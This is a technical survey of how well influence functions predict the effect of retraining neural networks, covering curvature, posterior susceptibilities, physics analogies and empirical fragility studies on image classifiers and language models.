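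| Curvature λ | Training to the minimum | Gradient flow, T = 10 | Posterior, γ/nβ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

A penalty that badly distorts the effect of full training may therefore describe a short run quite well. By the same rule, the γ/nβ of 10 in Baker and colleagues' experiments corresponds to T = 0.1, which is 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. The comparison assumes a fixed quadratic loss, so in a network it would apply at most to a short run starting from the trained weights.

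### What retraining has to satisfy

Retraining agrees with the influence function if the loss has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian, every run reaches that minimum, and the change in the data is small. The loss must also include any regularization used in training, such as a penalty on large weights.

Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition on the minimum because their curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, everywhere in weight space. Bae and colleagues give logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights as an example. If training converges, the starting point and the seed have no lasting effect, so the single-seed and seed-averaged responses are equal. With a constant learning rate and random batches, training doesn't fully converge, and the weights keep jittering around the minimum.

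The more a change to the data alters the curvature of the loss, the smaller it must be for the linear prediction to be accurate. In the one-weight example, the minimum is exactly h, so the prediction is right even at h = 1. If the loss on q′ were 3(w − 1)²/2, the minimum would be at 3h/(1 + 2h), while the influence function would predict 3h. These values are close at h = 0.01 (0.0294 and 0.03), but not at h = 0.5 (0.75 and 1.5) or h = 1 (1 and 3).

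The same steeper loss also gives an example of the posterior correction. For the observable w², the influence function and the response of the minimum are both zero, but the posterior response is −2/(nβ), or −0.067 at nβ = 30, because the posterior narrows.

Koh and Liang leave open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients from one hospital, because influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

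### Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang compared the formula with actual retraining on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Building H would take too long for a large model, so they solved Hs = ∇φ for the vector s with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only the product of H with a vector at each step. For one example, that product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They could then reuse s for every training image.

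Their first model was a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, a squared penalty on the weights and 55,000 training images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and used the formula to find the 500 training images whose removal was predicted to change its loss most. They retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, as expected in theory for a model with a unique minimum and a change of one part in 55,000. A random approximation to s that took less computation was also accurate.

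Including the curvature term H⁻¹ can change the sign of an influence. For a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang computed the influences of training images on a test image of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, but many of the 7s turned out to be harmful when they included it.

The formula also needs a smooth loss. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and found that the formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing images. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95. Many neural networks contain units with similar corners.

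The hardest test used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with smooth units and only 2,616 weights. Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of the MNIST training set for 500,000 steps, but it hadn't converged. Another 500,000 steps, each using all of this data, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss didn't curve upward in every direction, so the Hessian was not positive definite, and they added 0.01 to each of its diagonal entries (damping). For the 100 images with the largest predicted effects, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

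After removing each image, Koh and Liang trained this network for another 30,000 steps from its trained weights, rather than retraining it from scratch. This warm start gave the network little chance of ending up in a different basin. The result supports the claim that the influence function describes what happens near one trained network, but it doesn't show what would happen from a fresh random start.

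A correlation of 0.86 is also compatible with predictions that are all too large or too small by the same factor, or that miss a shift common to all 100 runs. Such a shift is likely here, because a network that hasn't converged keeps improving with further training, no matter which image is removed. Koh and Liang show that, to a first approximation, this extra training moves the weights by the same amount whichever image is removed, so ignoring it is reasonable if the aim is to compare images. A greater limitation is that they chose the images by their predicted effects, so the test can't detect influential images that the formula wrongly ranked low.

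The network was also unusual because it had fewer weights than training images. Bae and colleagues note that networks with more weights than examples have many global minima, and that the details of training strongly affect which one they reach. Later experiments on deeper networks often found much weaker agreement between influence functions and retraining.

### When the Hessian has no inverse

If a loss has a whole valley of minima, its curvature along the valley is zero and its Hessian there has no inverse. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss depends only on their sum, being (w_1 + w_2)²/2 on q and (w_1 + w_2 − 1)²/2 on q′. Every pair of weights that adds up to h then minimizes the loss on the mixture. The sum still responds at the rate 1, but the response of w_1 alone depends on how training divides the change between the two weights. It is ½ if their learning rates are equal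 and ¾ if w_1 has three times the learning rate of w_2.

In the posterior, the division between w_1 and w_2 also depends on the prior. With a flat prior over the whole plane, the posterior can't be normalized because the valley is infinitely long. A Gaussian prior makes it normalizable, and if that prior is equally wide for both weights, the response of w_1 approaches ½ as nβ grows. A prior that lets w_1 vary more than w_2 gives w_1 a larger share. The posterior response therefore matches retraining only if the prior produces the same division as the optimizer.

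Damping also makes the influence function well defined here, but the damping strength then determines how far the weights move in flat directions, just as the strength of the Gaussian penalty does for the posterior.

Elliott and Murfet argue that intuitions about curvature still hold in such models if we restate them in terms of averages and covariances. Cov[φ, ΔL] involves no inverse, so it is defined as long as the posterior is proper and the averages are finite. Near a singular minimum, Elliott and Murfet separate the directions in which the loss is quadratic from those in which it rises only with the third or a higher power of distance. The Laplace approximation works in the quadratic directions but fails in the others.

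A model with a single weight shows what can happen in one of those other directions. Let the loss be w⁴/4 on q and w⁴/4 − w on q′, so that ΔL = −w. The minimum on q is at w = 0, where the curvature is also zero. The minimum on the mixture is at the cube root of h. Changing a thousandth of the data moves the minimum by 0.1, or 100 per unit of h, and changing a millionth moves it by 0.01, or 10,000 per unit. The rate grows without bound as h approaches zero, so the influence function is undefined even though the minimum is unique.

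With a flat prior, the posterior response of w is nβ Var[w] ≈ 0.68√(nβ), which is 6.8 at nβ = 100 and 68 at nβ = 10,000. The covariance is well defined at every nβ, but the response grows without bound as nβ increases.

Retraining for a limited time also gives a finite answer. Gradient flow started at w = 0 and run for time T has a response of exactly T. From any other start, the response after a long run is about 0.4T, so the starting point matters even though there is only one minimum. To match the run from zero, a researcher would need to set nβ to about 2.2T², which requires knowing the training time.

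## Equilibrium response and response over time in physics

In several of the examples above, the effect of retraining depended on the length of the run, although the posterior formula does not include time. Physicists make a similar distinction when a weak field disturbs a material. A static susceptibility describes how the material's equilibrium state with the field differs from its equilibrium state without it, while a dynamic response function describes how the material changes over time as it moves between the two. The posterior response is static in the first sense.

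### Comparing two equilibrium states

Take a magnet made of many spins, each pointing up or down. Let E(x) be the energy of an arrangement x of the spins, and let M(x) be its magnetization, the number of up spins minus the number of down spins. A field of strength b lowers the energy of arrangements that point its way, so the energy becomes E(x) − bM(x). In thermal equilibrium at inverse temperature β, the probability of x is proportional to

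exp(−β[E(x) − bM(x)]).

The static susceptibility of an observable φ is the derivative of its equilibrium average with respect to b, taken at b = 0. The static form of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem is

d⟨φ⟩_b/db = β Cov[φ, M],

where the covariance refers to the magnet without the field. If φ is the magnetization itself, the right side is β times its variance, so a magnet whose magnetization fluctuates widely on its own is also easy to magnetize.

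Replacing E with L, β with nβ, b with h and M with −ΔL turns this into the formula for the posterior response. The physicist's susceptibility therefore corresponds to the posterior response itself, which is divided by nβ to define χ for neural networks. Elliott and Murfet set out this correspondence, and the neural-network work uses the static form of the theorem. The derivation needs only the two probability distributions, so it holds however long the system takes to move from one equilibrium to the other, even if it never gets there.

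### Following the system through time

Now let the field vary with time. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, a set of lecture notes, defines the response function R by writing the shift in the average of φ at time t as

δ⟨φ(t)⟩ = ∫ R(t − t′) b(t′) dt′,

where the integral runs over all times t′ before t. R(τ) is the effect, per unit of strength, that remains at a time τ after a brief pulse of the field. If the field instead switches on at time 0 and stays constant, the effects of all the earlier moments add up, and the shift at time t is

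b ∫₀ᵗ R(τ) dτ.

If the magnet eventually settles into the equilibrium that belongs to the new field, this shift has to approach b times the static susceptibility. In that case,

static susceptibility = ∫₀^∞ R(τ) dτ.

The equality depends on the system reaching the new equilibrium. *Formal Fluctuation-Response Relations for Non-Stationary Systems* (Sokolov, 2026) adds that the integral is finite if the stationary states with and without the force both exist and are stable.

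The model with a single weight shows both outcomes. Under gradient flow on a loss of curvature λ, the effect of a small push to the weight decays as R(τ) = e^(−λτ). The response to a constant push over a run of length T is the integral of R from 0 to T, which is (1 − e^(−λT))/λ, the retraining response found earlier. The integral over all time is 1/λ, the value given by the influence function. With λ = 0.01, the response comes within 5 percent of this value at about T = 300. With λ = 0, the effect of a small push never decays, the response to a constant push grows in proportion to T, and there is no new equilibrium to compare with.

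Even when a final equilibrium exists, it may not be what people want to study. Chakraborty gives the example of a finite piece of metal in a constant electric field. A current flows for a while, but charge builds up at the surfaces until the current stops, so the equilibrium response of the current is zero. The conductivity that describes ordinary wires comes from the long period before the surface charge matters.

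### The theorem with time in it

The time-dependent form of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates R to fluctuations at two different times. Let C(τ) be the covariance between M at time 0 and φ at time τ in an undisturbed system at equilibrium. Then, for τ > 0,

R(τ) = −β dC(τ)/dτ.

On average, the system recovers from a small push in the same way as it recovers from a fluctuation of its own. Integrating both sides gives

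∫₀^∞ R(τ) dτ = β[C(0) − C(∞)].

C(0) is the ordinary covariance in the static theorem. The integral therefore equals the static susceptibility only if C(∞) is zero, meaning that the value of M now carries no information about φ in the distant future. If the system keeps some memory of its state forever, C(∞) may stay above zero, in which case the response over time is smaller than the static value.

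Applying the time-dependent form to training requires more than a posterior. In a physical system, friction and random kicks come from the same surroundings, and the theorem relies on the balance between them. SGLD's noise is the right size for this balance, apart from errors due to the step size and batches. The noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of batches, and nothing ensures that it balances the gradient steps in the same way.

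Sokolov derives a relation that doesn't need this balance. It applies to any memoryless random process with a stationary distribution p(x|b) that changes smoothly with b. Suppose the force has been on for a long time and then switches off. After a further time t, the remaining shift in φ is b times the average of φ(t)Y(0), where

Y(x) = d ln p(x|b)/db at b = 0.

For the posterior, Y is −nβ(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩), and setting t = 0 recovers the covariance formula. For ordinary training, nobody has a formula for Y. Finding one would require knowing how the distribution of trained weights changes with the data, which is what researchers want to predict.

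Many training runs also stop before they reach a stationary state. Sokolov's response function then depends on when the system started, when the force acted and when the measurement took place.

### A simulated magnet that stays in one state

Elliott and Murfet illustrate susceptibilities with the Ising model, in which each spin on a square grid has lower energy when it matches its neighbours. Above a critical temperature the spins are disordered. Below it, where β is above about 0.44, most spins line up, and the all-up and all-down arrangements are equally probable.

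Their grid is 20 by 20, with a wall of missing spins down the middle that has a gap of one site. They pick a probe spin in the left half and estimate its covariance with the total magnetization of each half. They draw 20,000 samples at each temperature with the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them based on how they change the energy. At moderate temperatures the covariances reveal the wall: the probe's covariance with the left half can be 25 or more times as large as its covariance with the right half. Well below the critical temperature, both covariances drop sharply.

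The collapse is an artefact of the simulation. Elliott and Murfet explain in a footnote that the chain gets trapped with the spins mostly up or mostly down, whereas the true equilibrium distribution contains both cases and has large covariances. A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. The left half has 200 spins, and at β = 0.7 nearly all of them agree. In equilibrium, up and down are equally probable, so the probe spin and the left magnetization both average zero. Their product is close to 200 in either case, so their covariance is also close to 200. For a chain that stays in the up state, the averages are close to 1 and 200, and the covariance is less than 1.

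A standard error computed from the trapped chain would not reveal the problem, because the samples vary so little. To reach the other state, the chain would have to pass through extremely improbable arrangements with a long boundary between up and down regions. On a finite grid it would eventually do so, but 20,000 samples are far too few.

If a real magnet points up and someone applies a weak field to one of its spins, the magnet stays up for any practical length of time, so the small covariance, taken within the up state, correctly predicts its response. The large covariance describes a collection of magnets that have had time to flip. Elliott and Murfet compare the trapped chain to a localized posterior, which stays near one trained network by design.

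An infinitely large magnet never flips. Chakraborty warns that the susceptibility can then depend on whether the field goes to zero before or after the magnet's size goes to infinity, and on the direction from which the field approaches zero.

### Applying a field before or after cooling

In a spin glass, such as copper containing a small percentage of manganese, the response depends on whether the experimenter cools the sample before or after applying the field. Some pairs of manganese spins have lower energy when they align and others when they oppose each other, so no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair. Below a freezing temperature, the spins settle into one of many disordered arrangements and then rearrange extremely slowly.

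If the experimenter cools the sample in a weak field, the magnetization stays roughly constant below the freezing temperature. If the sample is cooled before the same field is applied, the magnetization is lower and rises slowly over time. The sample, temperature and field are the same in both cases, but dividing magnetization by field gives two different susceptibilities.

A simplified model reproduces the main effect. Suppose the spins are independent, flip freely above the freezing temperature and lock completely below it. The equilibrium susceptibility of free spins is inversely proportional to temperature, so if it is 1 at the freezing temperature, it is 2 at half that temperature. A sample cooled in the field keeps the magnetization it had when it froze, so its measured susceptibility stays at 1. A sample cooled without the field locks with no net magnetization and doesn't respond to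 a field applied later, so its measured susceptibility is 0. In a real spin glass the spins interact and can still move a little, so a sample cooled without the field has a susceptibility above zero.

A cold start on altered data is a little like cooling in the field, because the change is present while the system settles. A warm start is more like applying the field after cooling. The comparison gives a reason to expect different results from the two procedures, but it gives no estimate of how large the difference would be in a network.

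### A training process that physicists can solve

The response over time can be calculated exactly for linear regression. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) studies a model with d weights that learns from N examples by stochastic gradient descent. The inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and each label is a fixed linear function of the input plus noise. Li and Goldenfeld let d and N go to infinity with the ratio α = d/N fixed, give a weight a small push during training, and calculate the average effect R(τ) that remains after a time τ.

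The curvature of the loss explains their result. A push along a direction of curvature λ decays as e^(−λτ), as in the model with one weight. N examples can curve the loss in at most N directions. If α is above 1, there are more weights than examples, and the loss is exactly flat along the other d − N directions, a fraction (α − 1)/α of the total. A push along these directions never decays, so R(τ) levels off at (α − 1)/α and its integral grows without bound.

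If α is below 1, the loss curves in every direction and R(τ) decays to zero. Its integral is the average of 1/λ, which in this model is

χ = α / [p(1 − α)],

where p is the probability that a training step uses any given example. As α approaches 1 from below, some of the curvatures approach zero, χ goes to infinity, and the time needed to settle grows as 1/(1 − α)². Without regularization, the susceptibility is therefore well defined for α below 1 and ill-defined from 1 upward.

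The table uses Li and Goldenfeld's formulas with p = 1 and a variance of 1 for both the label noise and the true weights.

| Weights per example, α | Part of a push that never decays | Susceptibility | Final test error, starting weights all zero | Final test error, starting weights with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | undefined | 2.5 | 3 |
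| 5 | 0.8 | undefined | 2.05 | 2.85 |

The starting weights have no effect on the final error below α = 1, but above it, runs that start from different weights end with different errors, even with the same data and loss. Simulations with 1,000 training examples matched the formulas for the final error on both sides of the threshold.

Li and Goldenfeld describe this as broken ergodicity. Given enough time, an ergodic system explores all the states open to it, so its behavior no longer depends on where it began. They find that the time-dependent fluctuation–dissipation theorem holds below α = 1 and fails above it, where part of the response is permanent. But even below α = 1, their theorem doesn't turn training into sampling from a chosen posterior. Its effective temperature is half the mean squared distance between the initial weights and the true ones, whereas a researcher computing a posterior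 susceptibility chooses nβ directly.

The static theorem needs only a proper posterior, so it still holds at α = 1. Above this threshold, there is no reason to expect an unregularized training run to produce the same number.

A squared penalty of strength c on the weights removes the sharp threshold. A push along a flat direction then decays as e^(−cτ), and the susceptibility is finite at every α. The penalty then largely determines the susceptibility, as the Gaussian penalty does for flat directions in a localized posterior. At α = 2 and p = 1, the formula gives a susceptibility of about 51 for c = 0.01 and about 501 for c = 0.001.

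### From a push on the weights to a change in the data

Li and Goldenfeld push the weights directly, whereas a change in the data acts on them through the gradient of ΔL. The difference matters above α = 1, where the trained model fits every example exactly, so each example's gradient is zero at the trained weights. Upweighting some of the existing examples therefore produces no push. Retraining from the same start on the reweighted examples leads to the same final weights, so the retraining response is zero.

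Adding a new example is very different, because training ignores the example at zero weight, but a long enough run fits it exactly at any positive weight. The model's final weights therefore jump at h = 0, and the derivative doesn't exist for an infinitely long run. For a finite run, the derivative is finite but eventually grows in proportion to the run's length. So whether the missing equilibrium causes trouble depends on the data change as well as on α.

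### How much this says about deep networks

Li and Goldenfeld think it likely that similar transitions occur across network architectures, but they know of no demonstration that the behaviour near the threshold is universal, and leave the question to future work. Caution is reasonable because deep networks differ from linear regression. In linear regression the curvature never changes during training, and all the minima form one connected flat set, so the only lasting memory is the position along that set. In a deep network the curvature changes as the weights move, and there may be many separate basins.

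The ratio α is also a poor guide to flatness in deep networks. Language models often train on more tokens than they have weights, so a simple count would put α below 1, yet their losses can still have flat directions because different settings of the weights can compute the same function. The regression model proves that training can keep a permanent memory of its starting point even when the loss has no separate basins, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how strong that memory is in a language model.

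*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies a model somewhat closer to a real network. The model has a layer of hidden units that square their inputs, so its loss isn't convex in the weights. The paper adds a squared penalty and compares gradient flow with Langevin dynamics, its noisy counterpart. As the noise goes to zero, the stationary distribution of the Langevin dynamics gives the same equations as gradient flow at long times, and it concentrates on global minima. An equilibrium distribution can therefore describe where training ends in at least one nonlinear model.

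That agreement depends on simplifying assumptions, which Martin and colleagues support with numerical experiments but don't fully prove. It also concerns the end point of training on one kind of data, and they don't calculate how that point would move if the data changed. In their model, a network with too few hidden units gets trapped at a higher loss.

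## Experiments in which influence functions missed the effect of retraining

Li and Goldenfeld calculated the retraining response exactly for linear regression, but nobody can do this for a deep network. Researchers can instead measure the response by changing the data and training again. The predictions of influence functions often matched these measurements poorly, partly because of the formula and partly because of the measurements themselves.

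### How retraining tests a prediction

The most direct test of influence functions is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher deletes one training example, retrains the model and records how much the loss on a test example changes. Repeating this for each of, say, 40 training examples gives 40 measured changes to compare with the 40 predicted by influence functions. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their ranks.

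Deleting a group of examples has a larger effect than deleting one, which makes the effect easier to measure. The predicted effect of deleting the group is the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each member.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence estimates predict the losses of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a typical setup, in which GPT-2 is retrained separately on each of 100 random halves of the training text. For each test passage, the influences of the examples in a subset are summed to predict the loss after retraining on that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured losses across the 100 subsets, averaged over test passages.

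Suppose there are only four training examples, and the influence function predicts that including a, b, c and d changes the loss on one test example by −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02. The six possible halves might give these results:

| Training subset | Predicted change | Measured loss | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −0.08 | 1.90 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | −0.06 | 1.98 | 2 | 3 |
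| b, c | −0.04 | 1.94 | 3 | 2 |
| a, d | −0.03 | 2.05 | 4 | 5 |
| b, d | −0.01 | 2.03 | 5 | 4 |
| c, d | +0.01 | 2.10 | 6 | 6 |

Four subsets are each one place out of order, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(6 × 35) = 0.89. The measured losses span 0.20 and the predictions only 0.09, but this difference doesn't affect the correlation.

If the effects of examples simply added up and retraining had no noise, the Pearson correlation would be the same across random halves as across single examples. Random halves give a stronger signal. If the effects of n examples have standard deviation σ, the total effect of a random half has a standard deviation of about σ√n/2, which is 50σ for 10,000 examples. Random variation between training runs can therefore hide the effect of one example and still be small compared with the difference between two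 halves. However, removing half the data at once is far from the small change that the derivative describes.

### From Iris to ImageNet

Koh and Liang reported good agreement between influence functions and retraining for one small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used leave-one-out tests with a warm start to check whether this held for other networks.

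Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. They used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so approximating its inverse couldn't cause errors. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on the full dataset, and for another 7,500 after each deletion of a training flower. They then picked the test flower with the highest loss and compared the predicted and measured effects on it of deleting each of the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

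For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so the experiment used a damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the predicted size of the change in the weights became especially unreliable beyond five layers. In a deeper network, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

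They then repeated Koh and Liang's experiment on MNIST with the same small network. With weight decay, the correlations for the 100 most influential training images were mostly good but ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlations were considerably lower for 100 images at the 30th percentile of predicted influence, a weaker part of the ranking that Koh and Liang had not tested.

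For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the 40 training images with the highest predicted influence and retrained for 6 percent of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks are listed in rough order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
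|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The decline with depth is clear on both datasets. The effect of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Small differences in the table mean little, because a correlation based on 40 images has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is near zero.

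Agreement was worse on harder datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the Spearman correlation was 0.11 in an experiment with several test images. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million weights. They chose two test images and deleted each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. After each deletion they retrained for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5 percent of the original training time. All the correlations were below 0.15.

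Basu and colleagues also ran a control on ImageNet by training for two more epochs without deleting anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. A shift common to all 50 runs wouldn't matter, but they also saw large variation among the measured effects, and it is hard to believe that removing one image in 1.2 million could change the loss this much. They suggested deleting groups instead, but in their preliminary group tests the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

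After this study, "fragile" became the standard description of influence functions in deep learning. Later work either tried to explain the fragility or questioned whether the experiments had shown it.

### Repeating the Iris experiments

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. The curvature of the loss increased with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the Spearman correlation. Epifano and colleagues pointed out that the earlier study had reported no significance tests.

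The result from Epifano and colleagues weakens the Iris evidence, though perhaps less than it seems to, because they retrained only the last layer after each deletion. With the earlier layers fixed, the loss of an ordinary classifier is convex in the last layer's weights, so this is close to logistic regression, where influence functions are known to work. Depth could therefore have had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates. On larger datasets, their results agreed with those unfavorable to influence functions. Over ten repetitions, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it dropped sharply for LeNet and VGG13.

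Epifano and colleagues also objected to the Spearman correlation, showing two cases where it was about 0.85. In the Iris case, the predicted and measured changes matched apart from scale, while in the MNIST case they differed greatly. This is a good reason to distrust a high correlation, but it doesn't explain why so many correlations were low.

Epifano and colleagues' objection to warm starts, in which retraining begins from the trained weights, is more relevant to the low correlations. They plotted the test loss during retraining and found that it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the measured change would include movement unrelated to the deleted image. But Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations with the predictions whether they used warm starts or retrained from scratch, so retraining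 from scratch might not have helped. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the tests are flawed, and that the accuracy of influence functions in large networks therefore remains unknown.

### The effect of one example and the effect of the seed

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer*, Bae and colleagues had already questioned whether influence functions should be judged against leave-one-out retraining. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) asked whether the effect of such retraining can be measured at all. They trained a small convolutional network on 150 images of three digits, then retrained it with each image left out in turn. For every dataset they used ten seeds and saved the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 networks trained with a given image and 50 trained without it. They could then test whether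 that training image's average effect on a test image was distinguishable from zero.

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect is zero. If deletions had no effect, an ordinary test would give an average p-value of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the p-values over all 135,000 pairs of a training digit and a test digit, and over 250,000 pairs in a similar experiment with 500 CIFAR-10 images.

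| Source of randomness | Three digits, 150 training images | CIFAR-10, 500 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Different initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Same initial weights, different batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Most digits had a consistent effect when the initial weights were the same, but noise often hid the effect of a single image when they differed. On CIFAR-10 there was little sign of a consistent effect in either case. Consistent effects were harder to detect in larger models. When only the batches varied, adding a third layer to the network raised the average p-value on the digits from 0.025 to 0.370, and a vision transformer with about 600,000 trainable weights had an average of 0.786.

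These figures are more about the average over seeds than the response of one model. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the noise by comparing each network trained without the image to every network trained with it, including those from other seeds. Two runs with the same seed may stay closer together, which would make their difference less noisy but possibly specific to that seed.

Even a perfect prediction would correlate poorly with a measurement this noisy. Suppose the true effects of the tested examples have standard deviation s, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation v. The correlation between the true effects and the measured ones is

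s / √(s² + v²).

If the noise is as large as the signal, even an estimator that gets every true effect exactly right can be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured effects. If the noise is three times as large, the correlation falls to 0.32, which is lower than many of the correlations on which the reputation of influence functions is based. Averaging k independent retrainings per example divides the noise variance by k. In the second case, raising the correlation to 0.9 would take 39 retrainings per example, or 1,560 runs for 40 examples.

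The formula also suggests why the choice of examples matters so much. Training images at the 30th percentile of predicted influence have similar predicted effects. If their true effects are also similar, s is small, and the correlation will be low even if the noise and prediction quality are the same as for the top images. A test image with a high loss tends to have a large gradient, so deletions change its loss more and s is larger. This may partly explain the better results for the highest-loss images in most rows of the earlier table.

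But noise doesn't explain everything. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the predictions and the measurements over their 50 networks, and the averages still didn't correlate for the two-layer network on the digits. The influence functions did correlate with the effect of taking one extra training step on an example, a much more local change than retraining.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, tested the language model BERT and a ResNet. They found that influence functions' predictions became less accurate as training on the altered data continued. This happened even when they removed the randomness from training, so seed noise cannot be the only cause.

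Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing methods on pairs of images whose measured effect is stable across seeds. Such pairs are rare but appeared in most of their experiments. Using them would test an estimator more fairly, but a good result would apply only to such pairs.

### Fine-tuned language models

Leave-one-out tests are even harder with language models because there are more training examples and each training run takes more compute. Recent studies have therefore mostly tested whether influence functions can identify a group of examples that matters for some behaviour.

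In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. In Llama 2, fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the rate of harmful answers at 0.48 percent, while a mixture that also contained 20 harmful examples raised it to about 90 percent. The harmful examples, taken together, were clearly responsible for the increase.

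Influence functions still had trouble finding the harmful examples when they were rare. When harmful examples made up half of the mixture, the example ranked as most influential for a harmful answer was usually a harmful one. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, a random pick would be harmful 8 percent of the time. In Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful 0.3 percent of the time with one influence method and 7.3 percent with another, compared with 97.7 percent when examples were ranked by comparing the model's internal representations of them. Li and colleagues didn't delete the top-ranked examples and retrain in this test, so it doesn't measure the error in the influence estimate for any single example. It does show that both influence methods usually ranked a harmless example above the known cause of the behaviour, which is a serious problem.

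Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and studied how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples using EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the inverse Hessian, and selected the 2.5 percent predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5 percent predicted to discourage it most. For each group, they deleted the examples or doubled their weight, then fine-tuned again from the same base model with the same data order. Random groups served as controls.

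The results were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights didn't steadily increase or decrease the behaviour. Influence functions failed here on the kind of change they are supposed to predict, although doubling a weight is not a very small change.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect. In a further experiment on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, the target behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The model initially scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard test of this behaviour.

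| Change to the fine-tuning data | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite their answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to encourage refusal slightly lowered the score, and deleting them lowered it less than deleting random ones. But rewriting their answers lowered it far more than rewriting random answers. Influence functions therefore found examples relevant to refusal but failed to predict the effect of reweighting them. Rewriting changes an example's gradient, so the original influence score isn't a prediction of the rewrite's effect.

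### Language models trained from scratch

Two studies of grammar had more success. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, they trained one model on all the text and another, with the same initial weights, on the text without the sentences containing the pattern. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with words like "anymore", which normally need a negative such as "not", cut accuracy on that pattern from 86 to 54 percent, close to chance. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the model had learned the pattern from those sentences.

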